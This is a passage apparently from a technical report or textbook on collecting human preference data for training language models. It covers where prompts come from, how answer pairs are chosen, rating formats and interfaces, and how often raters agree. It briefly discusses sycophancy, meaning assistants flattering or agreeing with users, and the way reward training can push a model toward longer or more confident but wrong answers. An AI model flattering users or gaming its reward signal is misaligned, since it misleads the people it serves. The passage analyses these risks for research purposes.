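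Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He reads Anthropic's campaign as a search for evidence because it relied on raters' own understanding. Neither fits perfectly, since OpenAI also asked candidate raters for which groups they could identify sensitive speech, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which made their judgments less independent.

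He also criticizes OpenAI for telling raters to check whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless without saying whose standard to use. He suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why raters often disagree, but he does not test this. The criticism is somewhat unfair to the full guidelines, which define and rank the three words. It applies better to the customer assistant test, where OpenAI asks for the rater's own preference in the middle of a set of company rules.

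Confusing the roles can also mislead the public. If a company presents its raters as the public's representatives but selects them for agreeing with its staff, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it still controls.

### A different role for each question

Coyne recommends splitting judgments into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each. The developer can decide on style. Experts should check a medication dose, and a sample of the community can show what people find offensive. For political controversies, he prefers a representative group with real authority.

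In the fossil fuel example, energy experts would check the figures, raters trained in OpenAI's preferences would judge the tone, and a representative group would decide whether the climate paragraph belongs there. This improves on asking one person for an overall verdict, because the experts' taste in prose would carry no special weight and the developer would not treat political disagreement as careless work. Coyne also cites earlier experiments in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall ones.

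The reward model still has to score one answer higher. Suppose the experts find B slightly more accurate, the style raters prefer A, and the representative group votes 55 to 45 for B. The result depends on how much each judgment counts. Coyne leaves open how much each should count, but points out that any method with a single final score weighs values against one another, and that the three roles also apply to choosing the weights. A developer that sets the weights can keep the representative group but give its vote almost no influence. OpenAI itself wrote a weighting rule of this sort in its three conditions for preferring a more helpful answer.

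Someone also has to decide which dimension a dispute belongs to, and that decision determines who will settle it. The missing climate paragraph is a question of accuracy if its absence misleads the reader, of style if the paragraph would be padding, and of politics if people disagree about whether an assistant should raise the subject. Coyne's proposal makes these choices easier to see and criticize, but the developer still makes them.

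### When the rules change during a campaign

Guidelines rarely stay the same throughout a campaign. A developer can try a draft on a small batch, collect the cases that raters dispute or ask about, settle them, and add the decisions to the guidelines as new rules or examples. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* described weekly meetings with ChatGPT's raters in which the company answered their questions and clarified its guidance.

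One of the published InstructGPT guidelines gives raters two conflicting scales, probably because OpenAI changed the scale without correcting the rest of the page. It asks raters to score, from 0 to 2, how plausibly an answer continues a piece of text. The definitions below run from 1 to 7, with 7 for an excellent continuation, but in a later example a plausible answer gets a 2. A good continuation would therefore get a 2 from a rater who followed the example and a 6 or 7 from one who followed the definitions.

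Most amendments change the meaning of labels less visibly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the answer with the climate paragraph before OpenAI adds its rule against qualifiers, and only 20% do afterwards. If the developer pools equal numbers of early and late labels, the answer with the paragraph wins 45% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would learn to score the answer without it about 0.2 points higher, instead of the 1.4 points that the new rule implies. The pooled comparisons would not show that the raters had followed two different rules.

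Rules can also change between generations of models. In 2022, OpenAI wanted answers to correct false premises. In an example from the 2024 Spec, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has described the scientific consensus. The ideal reply says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and the non-ideal one says that the claim contradicts the evidence. A rater trained on the earlier rule might well have chosen the non-ideal reply. OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on the principle behind the example.

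A developer can limit the damage from changing guidelines by storing the guideline version with every label and having raters judge a sample of early items again under the new rules. If many answers change, it can relabel or discard the older data. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it planned to publish new versions regularly in a public repository, which lets outsiders follow changes in the stated policy. They would still need the dates of the labels to know which version a rater could have used.

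Changes to guidelines can also affect evaluations. When OpenAI tested several generations of its models against its Model Spec, newer models complied better. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to better training, but says a small part arises because it judged older models by policies written after their release.

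## Where prompts, conversations and answer pairs come from

Raters can only judge the prompts and answers that a developer gives them. If most prompts ask for short stories, the reward model gets little training in scoring code. Choosing between two answers also can't correct a mistake that both contain.

### Who writes the prompts

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it had few suitable prompts because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so it asked raters to write some. The raters invented tasks freely, wrote instructions followed by several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Another rater had first reduced those applications to vague task descriptions to protect the applicants' privacy.

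OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it to customers, whose prompts then supplied most of the comparison data. It took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and not from customers' finished products. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model there, an alert told them that OpenAI could train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues list the sources of the training prompts:

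| Used for | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | none | 31,144 |

OpenAI's customers wrote 80% of the prompts in the comparison data but 11% of those in the demonstrations, and raters wrote the rest. The raters' share of the demonstrations makes their prompts look more varied than they were, because OpenAI turned a single instruction with several examples into several prompts.

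OpenAI removed prompts that began with the same long passage as another prompt, and kept at most about 200 per organization so one busy customer couldn't dominate the data. It also filtered out training prompts that contained personal data, and tested its models on prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training.

Customers wrote much shorter prompts than raters did. In the demonstration data, the median customer prompt had 67 tokens (words or parts of words), while the median rater prompt had 324. Many of the raters' prompts included worked examples. Customers' prompts could also be unclear, and raters marked about 8% of the prompts in the comparison training set as ambiguous.

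OpenAI's results suggest that realistic prompts matter a lot. The company trained two other versions of GPT-3 on public research tasks, one on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and the other on about a million from T0. On customers' prompts, raters chose these versions over the one trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstrations less than 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that research datasets favor tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. The research datasets also differed from OpenAI's demonstrations in the kind of answers they contained, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

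A developer without customers can use chat logs that users or researchers have published. These contain real requests, but people who share their conversations may not be typical users and may not have expected a company to train on those conversations.

Raters are more useful when a developer knows what its model lacks. For Llama 3, Meta listed mathematical skills, identified the ones its model was weak at, and asked people to write problems that required those skills. But people paid to write requests don't need the answers, so they may ask for things that few users want.

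Language models can also write prompts. Meta had Llama 3 write programming problems based on random snippets of code, which helped cover unusual topics. Meta used these problems for demonstrations, not for human comparisons. Model-written prompts cost little to produce, but a developer still has to check that they resemble what users ask.

### Comparing replies in a live conversation

A single prompt leaves out much of what happens in a chat, where users correct the assistant, add details or change their minds. Bai and colleagues captured this by having raters talk to a working model:

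1. The rater writes a message, such as a request for help or a question.
2. The screen shows two replies, which may come from the same model or from different ones.
3. The rater picks the more helpful and honest reply and marks how strongly they prefer it.
4. The conversation continues from that reply, and the rater writes the next message.

This method can reveal faults that only appear after several messages. For Llama 3, Meta asked raters to write standing instructions for the assistant and then check whether it followed them. In one example, the assistant is a meal planner for a family of seven. It should plan three days of meals unless the user asks for two, and provide a grocery list once the user approves the plan.

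Each choice determines what raters see next, because the conversation continues from the reply they pick. Suppose one reply lists a week of dinners and the other first asks about allergies. If the rater picks the question, the conversation continues with allergies and the developer never learns how the rater would have responded to the list. Picking the better reply each time also leaves fewer cases in which the assistant has to recover from its own bad answer. In Anthropic's red-teaming task, raters picked the worse reply instead, so those conversations got worse as they went on.

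Live conversations also require a model that runs whenever raters are working. A developer can generate all the answers to single prompts in advance, but in a live conversation the rater has to wait for each pair. The wait is longer if the system writes 16 candidates for every reply it displays.

Developers usually split a conversation into one training example per choice, each including the earlier messages. Four choices from one conversation share a rater and often a topic, so they add less variety than four separate prompts. Later choices are still usable. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted raters' choices slightly better at the first turn than at later turns, where accuracy was nearly constant.

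### Should the prompt's author judge the answers?

In Anthropic's protocol, raters always judge replies to their own messages. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged replies to strangers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have misread what a customer wanted. OpenAI told them to skip very unclear prompts, which avoids guesswork but removes some of the requests an assistant most needs to learn to handle.

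Raters who write their own prompts know what they meant, but they may also reward flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the question of whether someone else should judge the replies to avoid sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, and credits the question to the AI researcher John Schulman. A rater who writes "I think my essay is ready to submit" may prefer the reply that agrees. Another person could judge the essay more impartially, but wouldn't know whether the rater wanted a full critique or a last check for typos.

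The textbook leaves open whether prompt writers should also judge the replies, and notes that live conversations become impractical if they can't. A developer could let prompt writers choose between replies during the conversation and have a second rater judge the same pairs later. That would roughly double the cost of labeling, but it would show how often prompt writers prefer replies that agree with them.

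### How developers choose the two answers

Raters and the reward model learn little from two nearly identical answers. The simplest way to get different answers is to run one model twice with some randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. Higher temperatures therefore produce more varied answers, but also more strange ones.

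Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2 and also took the two answers from different versions of the model. For Llama 3, it used models trained on different mixtures of data, and some of these models were stronger at particular skills such as programming. This makes the two answers differ more, but it can mislead the reward model. If the more accurate model also uses more headings, the comparisons don't show whether raters liked the accuracy or the headings.

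Another method is best-of-k, in which a reward model picks the best of k answers, usually 16 in Anthropic's campaign. On average, the best of 16 random answers scores higher than about 94% of the model's answers, so raters see much better answers than they otherwise would. But they never see good answers that the reward model wrongly scored low, so they can't correct those mistakes.

Developers also decide how many answers to show raters per prompt. OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers, which produced many pairs quickly, but pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit, fitting the training pairs too closely and predicting new ones less well. OpenAI fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together. Meta showed only two answers so that its raters could cover more prompts.

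### Why developers want answers from the current model

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it trained on. Bai and colleagues give an example of a failure, in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is fluent and detailed but gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the correct figures are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the wrong answer much higher. This may be because Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

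The same problem arises when training changes the assistant's style, and it is the main argument for on-policy data. Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on answers from the newest assistant. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all its comparisons but used mainly the latest batches to train the assistant directly with DPO.

There is less direct evidence for the practice than its popularity suggests. When Meta tested a public reward model from the Open Assistant project on its own helpfulness comparisons, the model predicted raters' choices 54% of the time, little better than chance. Meta's own reward model was right 63% of the time. The two models were trained on judgments from different raters following different guidelines, so the source of the answers is only one possible reason for the gap. Meta also mixed public datasets into its training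 data and saw no harm.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes on-policy data as particularly important, citing RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, but acknowledges that the need for such data is not well documented.

### Pairs that are too close to call

As Llama 2 improved, Meta's raters saw a growing share of near-ties, because both answers were often good. These labels are much harder to learn from. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, its helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 81% of the time when the rater had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when the rater had called the difference negligible or was unsure.

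Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest preference. For Llama 3, Meta went further and trained only on pairs whose winner raters had marked "better" or "significantly better", discarding those marked "slightly" or "marginally" better. This removes a lot of noise but wastes paid work. If raters put 60% of pairs in the two lower categories, the developer pays for five comparisons for every two it keeps.

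Meta also tried to get clearer differences between answers by making prompts harder as the model improved, and by letting raters edit the preferred answer or have the model revise it. The revised answer then ranked above the original, which ranked above the rejected answer.

Discarding close calls seems to contradict the theory behind active selection, which is that close calls carry the most information. In active selection, a reward model scores many possible pairs and the developer sends raters the ones with the least certain predictions. But a prediction of 50% may mean either that raters are divided, in which case another label adds little, or that the reward model was trained on too few similar pairs, in which case a label is valuable.

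A developer can separate these cases by training several reward models and comparing their predictions. If all of them predict 50%, raters are probably split. If the predictions range from 10% to 90%, the pair is worth labeling. When raters call the difference between two answers negligible, the pair is more likely to be one that splits raters, so a developer can reasonably seek out uncertain pairs before labeling and still discard near-ties afterwards.

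### When both answers are wrong

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. Answer A correctly breaks this into 340 + 68 but gets the sum wrong, giving 398. Answer B gives 441 with no working. A rater who checks the arithmetic will choose A.

The label records only that A beat B, not that 398 is wrong. The reward model might equally learn to favor a sound method or longer answers, since either would explain the choice. If raters check the working in many such pairs, longer answers with bad arithmetic will sometimes lose, so a sound method will explain the choices better than length does. If raters only glance at the answers, the assistant may learn to produce convincing but incorrect working.

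In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe in 35% of comparisons. A reward model predicted the rater's choice 94% of the time when only the preferred answer was safe, but 60% of the time when both were unsafe. Meta also asked raters to record which answers were safe, and adding these labels to training raised the share of unsafe answers that the reward model detected from 73% to 90%. For arithmetic, a developer could likewise ask raters whether each answer is correct as well as which is better.

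Even so, comparisons of weak answers can improve a stronger model. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a toy goal, changing the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their model normally averaged 5.9 headings. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1.

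The model had learned that more headings are better and used far more than either example had. This extrapolation is useful when the preferred answer was chosen for its accuracy, but training can exaggerate length or a confident tone just as much if the answer was chosen for those.

Geng and colleagues then tried a realistic task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with a standard dataset built from much stronger models. The model that wrote the preferred answers scored only 57.5. None of the answers came from the model being trained, so on-policy data is not always necessary, though the experiment doesn't show whether on-policy data would have worked better.

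Across 21 datasets, results generally improved as the average quality gap between paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. This fits Meta's decision to discard near-ties, although Geng and colleagues measured average gaps for whole datasets, not individual pairs. Two datasets made the model worse. Each matched answers from a very large model with answers from another large one, and the researchers suspect that training taught the smaller model to avoid good answers along with worse ones.

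No human compared the answers in these experiments. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose the same answer about 80% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave a similar average score of 62.9, so the method works even when many labels are wrong, as long as the preferred answers are better on average.

Human errors may do more harm because raters often share the same biases. Geng and colleagues also proved, for a much simpler model, that learning from two weak sources can work, but only if the sources' errors don't reinforce the model's own too strongly. If an assistant already sounds overconfident and raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant ones, collecting more of their comparisons would make the problem worse.

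## Experiments on question format, rating scales and interfaces

Raters who hold the same opinion of two answers can still label them differently, depending on whether they score the answers, pick a winner or rank them. Suppose a user asks about the difference between baking soda and baking powder. Answer A explains in three sentences that soda needs an acidic ingredient such as yogurt, that powder already contains an acid, and that replacing a spoon of soda takes about three spoons of powder. Answer B is longer and friendlier and suggests recipes for both, but claims that cooks can swap soda and powder spoon for spoon. A rater who spots the mistake may still like the recipes.

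### One item in different formats

| Format | What the rater might enter |
|---|---|
| Single score from 1 to 7 | A: 6, B: 5 |
| Choice without ties | A |
| Choice with ties | A, or "equal" if the recipes make up for the mistake |
| Strength on eight points (Anthropic) | The third box from A's end |
| Strength on four levels (Meta's Llama models) | A is "better" |
| Ranking of four to nine answers (OpenAI's InstructGPT) | A, C, D, B |
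| Scores on separate attributes plus an overall preference (NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference) | Correctness: A 4, B 2. Helpfulness: A 3, B 3. Overall: A slightly better |
| Marked text | Highlights "spoon for spoon" as false |
| Written reason | "B has nicer ideas, but the swap could ruin a cake." |

If a form has no tie option, undecided raters have to guess, and their guesses look the same as firm preferences. Adding the option avoids this but also lets raters skip difficult comparisons. Anthropic's scale had no midpoint, but the company discarded the weakest preferences, in effect treating the two central boxes as ties.

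The more detailed formats help explain why raters chose A. From the choice alone, a reward model might learn that raters like short answers, whereas a low correctness score or a highlighted sentence points to the false claim. These formats take longer to fill in, and they help only if raters understand the attributes in the same way.

Developers can combine formats. InstructGPT's raters first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses on a separate page, where OpenAI encouraged ties.

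### How much a ranking contains

A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer pairs with K − 1 others and multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice. This formula gives InstructGPT's 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

These pairs are not independent. If a rater puts A above C and C above D, then A must be above D, so the third pair records no new decision. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If a rater overlooks the false claim in B and ranks B first instead of last, that reverses three of the six pairs.

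Pairs taken from the same ranking overlap in the information they provide. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, but four answers have only 24 possible orders, while six independent choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but the 362,880 possible orders match the number of results from about 18.5 independent two-way choices. The 36 pairs therefore contain at most about half the information of 36 independent choices. A million pairs from rankings are worth less than a million pairs from different prompts, although a report may describe both as a million comparisons.

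### What disappears with preference strength

When developers train only on the winner, "significantly better" and "slightly better" have the same effect on the reward model.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't recover how strongly raters prefer an answer, because its scores depend only on how many raters choose it. Suppose two answers differ only by a typo. If 95% of raters choose the clean one, the formula scores it about 3 points higher, even if all of them find it only slightly better. If 60% of raters find another answer much better than its rival and 40% find it much worse, its lead is only 0.4 points. An assistant trained on these scores could be rewarded more for fixing the typo than for improving something that raters feel strongly about.

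For Llama 2, Meta used preference strength by subtracting a margin, m, from the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − m)))

The margin is larger when the rater reports a stronger preference. If the preferred response scores 0.5 points higher than the other, the training loss is 0.47 without a margin, 0.97 with a margin of 1 for a slight preference, and 2.58 with a margin of 3 for a strong one. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the rater saw a big difference.

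This only helps if different raters judge strength in roughly the same way. If one person often clicks "significantly better" and another rarely does, the margin partly reflects their rating habits.

### Do scores and choices give the same winner?

A developer can turn scores for individual answers into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking raters to choose directly. They split 26 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers into two groups of 13. One group scored 1,000 answers from 1 to 7. The other judged the same answers in 500 pairs and could call the two answers in a pair equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combines the labels of three.

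The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. They would have matched on about 33% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11. Most of the remaining 60%, which Bansal and colleagues describe as an inconsistency problem, are mild mismatches. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, which is still a lot because it is about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

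Scores produced more ties than direct choices (41% against 31%). One likely reason is that raters scored about 80% of the answers above 4 out of 7, which left only three points to tell those answers apart. Combining raters' scores may also have added ties. In a related check, the researchers averaged three scores and rounded to a whole number, which can erase small differences.

The numerical scale doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When raters scored both answers side by side, the winner still differed from the one based on individual scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Seeing the answers together may draw attention to different qualities. A rater who sees only answer B might enjoy the recipes and miss the false claim about swapping, but seeing A's three-spoon rule as well would make the contradiction obvious.

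Bansal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which qualities matter in each format. They write in their summary that raters gave denser answers higher scores but favored accuracy when choosing between two answers. In one of their examples, however, the raters who chose between answers favored the denser one, while those who scored them penalized it. They give too few examples to settle the question.

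The experiment also used different raters for each format, and raters often disagree even when the format stays the same. When raters chose directly between answers, a fourth rater matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only the rater or only the majority called the answers equal. Much of the mismatch between scores and choices might therefore have appeared even if both groups had used the same format.

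### The same raters in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by giving both tasks to the same people. They used 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science took part, with two judging each pair. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer and marked how much better it was. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" but deliberately left the word undefined.

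Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect raters to agree more about which answer is better than about what score each deserves. The students' labels offer little support for this:

| Agreement between two students | Winner worked out from scores | Winner chosen directly |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 54% | 59% |
| Same result, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

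Weighted kappa counts opposite winners as a more serious disagreement than a winner and a tie. Direct choices led to more exact matches but also more outright contradictions, and the chance-corrected figures are almost equal. This result comes from a single class with vague instructions. It shows only that comparisons are not always more consistent.

Students also contradicted themselves across formats. Their scores and direct choices gave the same result for 60% of pairs and opposite winners for 12%, close to the 14.2% in the earlier experiment. Part of the 12% may come from people sometimes changing their answers even when the question stays the same. No student did the same task twice, so the experiment couldn't measure how often this happened.

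In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, the weighted kappa for winners was 0.50 between one student's two formats and about 0.4 between two students using the same format. Changing the format clearly mattered, but changing the person seems to have mattered at least as much. Dsouza and Kovatchev argue instead that agreement was weaker across formats than within one, and that scores and choices may therefore measure different things. Agreement was weaker across formats only after they removed the items with the largest disagreements, which naturally raises agreement within a format.

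The items that divided students most were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of about 25%. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on how the task is set up than on the item. But with only two raters per item, one careless answer can make an easy pair look difficult. Finding out whether a pair is hard to judge only in one format would require several raters per item.

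### Breaking long answers into claims

An interface can also change how raters read. In *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. The screen links similar claims with a line and a keyword, and shows claims in paler gray if another model rates them as less relevant to the user's question. With the baking answers, a line might connect A's three-spoon rule to B's spoon-for-spoon claim. The original answers stay on the screen.

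The researchers tested the interface with 160 native English speakers on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each person judged five pairs in the new interface and five in an ordinary one. With the new interface, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, while the average judgment took 18 seconds longer. Among the 138 people who weren't always fully certain of their choices, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.

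"Accuracy" here means agreement with the label in Anthropic's dataset. Shi and colleagues treat that label as the truth, but it is usually one rater's choice, and Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the raters. The new interface may have helped people notice real differences, or it may have led them to rely on the same cues as Anthropic's raters.

The gain is also small. With five pairs per interface, 4.7 percentage points is less than a quarter of an extra match per person. All participants judged pairs from the same set of ten, which the researchers filtered to exclude short answers, large differences in length and specialist subjects. The improvement is statistically significant across participants, but ten pairs are too few to tell how well it would hold for other prompts.

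Another test with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Their judgments agreed with the dataset 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the shading. Each version received 108 judgments, so about one fewer judgment agreed without the links and about four fewer without the shading. People found the full version the most useful, but the test gives little evidence about which feature improves the labels.

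Comparing responses claim by claim works better for factual accuracy than for tone or style, which depend on the whole text. One participant warned that raters might analyze the parts without getting an overall impression. The shading could also introduce its own bias, because raters may skip a claim that the model wrongly marks as irrelevant. If the model printed the spoon-for-spoon claim in pale gray, raters could miss the main reason to prefer A.

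### Showing AI help only after a first judgment

A developer can reduce this risk by delaying the AI's help. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked people to compare actions by AI agents that had access to private information. An agent writing to someone's manager, for example, might mention a medical diagnosis when it only needs to explain an absence. The procedure has three steps:

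1. The rater marks whether each action leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, chooses the better one and writes a reason.
2. After the rater submits this judgment, the screen reveals an AI-written summary of the information in each action, including details that appear in only one of them. The summary doesn't assess privacy or relevance.
3. The rater may revise the labels, the choice and the reason.

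Delaying the AI's summary until raters have recorded a first judgment keeps the AI from influencing that judgment, and raters can still correct an oversight afterward. The summary can influence the revised judgment even if it states no opinion, because it may make one detail more prominent than another. A developer should therefore store both judgments.

The finished dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Raters agreed on the better action 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. For omissions the agreement rate was almost as high, at 75.8%, but kappa was only 0.12, partly because raters marked just 16.5% of actions as omitting something. Raters also didn't see the agent's full records, so whether they marked an action as omitting something depended largely on what the action next to it included.

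These figures describe the whole procedure, so they can't show what the summary contributed. Comparing first and revised labels would show how often people changed their minds. To find out whether the summary caused the changes, a developer would also need a group that gets a second look without the summary.

### Training raters to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Raters compared short paths in a computer game where a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

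Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for −3. A rater who adds up the points prefers the first path, but one who looks for good decisions prefers the second, because the extra moves needed after the detour lose more points than the coins gain. An algorithm designed to assume either rule learns incorrectly if raters follow the other.

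The researchers tested three ways to influence raters:

- They displayed the total points or the cost of bad decisions for each path. Both displays shifted choices towards the corresponding rule, but a real developer rarely knows these numbers.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. This worked for both rules in the same game. In a new game, only the training on adding up points had a significant effect on choices.
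- They changed the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards adding up points, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect in the original game.

The tests of training and wording had only nine or ten people per group. Each person made dozens of choices, and the significance tests compare individual choices, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence on the results. The results also don't transfer directly to chat. A rater who compares single answers has no sequence of moves to assess, so the two rules mostly lead to the same choice. They could lead to different choices when raters judge long conversations or agents that work through many steps.

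In the game, unlike in chat, the researchers know the true value of every action, so they could check whether a reward function learned from the labels led to good play. The other experiments don't answer the equivalent question about assistants. Neither Dsouza and Kovatchev nor Shi and colleagues trained a model on their new labels, and Bansal and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from GPT-3.5. Tamber and colleagues did train agents using their human annotations, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the delayed summary.

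In the game, labels that fit the algorithm better usually led to better play, but not always. People trained to add up points followed that rule more closely than untrained people, yet the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse. When people learned to judge decisions in one game and then rated another, their choices didn't fit the rule measurably better, but the learned reward functions led to near-optimal play more often. A developer that checked only how well the labels fit its assumptions would have picked the wrong training in both cases.

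## Studies that repeat the same judgment: how far raters agree

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair of answers, but some projects have collected several raters' judgments of the same pair, or the same rater's judgment twice. Agreement ranges from 38% to nearly 80%, though much of the difference comes from who the raters were, what they judged, and how many options they had.

### Reported agreement rates

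The older figures come from the InstructGPT and Anthropic campaigns and from a 2019 OpenAI project. In the OpenAI project, raters picked the best of four story continuations or four summaries of a Reddit post. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific judge pairs from Anthropic's dataset and compared their choices with the existing labels. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, three people chose between answers in the same conversations.

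| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training raters with one another | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT: evaluation-only raters with one another | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022: researchers with raters | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI, 2019, stories: raters with one another | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI, 2019, stories: researchers with raters | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
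| OpenAI, 2019, stories: researchers with one another | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| OpenAI, 2019, summaries: raters with one another | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI, 2019, summaries: researchers with raters | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI, 2019, summaries: researchers with one another | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Wu: new raters with existing labels | 2 | 56.1% | 0.12 |
| *AttuneBench*: three pairs of raters | 2 | 49.1%, 61.2%, 62.6% | −0.02, 0.21, 0.23 |

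The last column gives the reported kappa for AttuneBench. The other values in that column were calculated with the same formula, on the assumption that random raters would pick each option equally often.

Anthropic's 63% agreement and the 44% between OpenAI's researchers and raters on the story task are both about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time on Anthropic's task, which had two options, and a quarter of the time on OpenAI's, which had four.

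The studies also used different kinds of raters. InstructGPT's training raters were a screened team with shared guidelines, while Wu's participants were newcomers, and most of the labels they had to match came from raters who had written the conversations themselves. A dataset with more close calls will also show lower agreement, even if its raters are just as careful.

Some projects count agreement among more than two people. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge answers about images, had three experts label each item. Better instructions raised unanimity from 61% to 75% on whether an answer was correct. When three people give yes-or-no labels, 75% unanimity means that two of them chosen at random agree about 83% of the time. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement between pairs of raters directly, and they agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples.

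Rare labels again make the agreement rate misleading. In *PairPref* (2026), two people agreed on 97.75% of 400 judgments about whether a request was answerable. Their kappa was still −0.01, because they rejected only nine requests between them and never the same one.

Filtering can change measured agreement as much as anything the raters do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, where four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 0.39 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored both answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.89 across 40,476 samples. The 0.39 figure includes samples with high disagreement that NVIDIA had left out of the original HelpSteer2 release and Zhang and colleagues restored, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that NVIDIA's raters had become that much more consistent.

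### What 73% agreement could mean

Suppose every pair has a right answer, each rater finds it with the same probability p, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 73%, p is about 0.84, so each rater is right 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

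With five raters this rises to 97%. Under these assumptions, disagreement is only noise, and a developer can remove most of it by paying for more labels.

But the same 73% can arise when no one makes a mistake:

| Situation | Two raters agree | The same rater agrees on a second try | What a majority of three produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a right answer, and raters slip 16% of the time | 73% | 73% | The right answer, 93% of the time |
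| Every pair divides people 84 to 16 by taste | 73% | 100% | The larger group's favorite, 93% of the time |
| People all agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest | 73% | 100% | A coin toss on more than half the pairs |

When people differ by taste, a rater's label is in effect a random draw from the population. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) interprets the standard preference model this way. Extra raters then give a better estimate of which answer is more popular, but that answer still isn't right for the other 16%.

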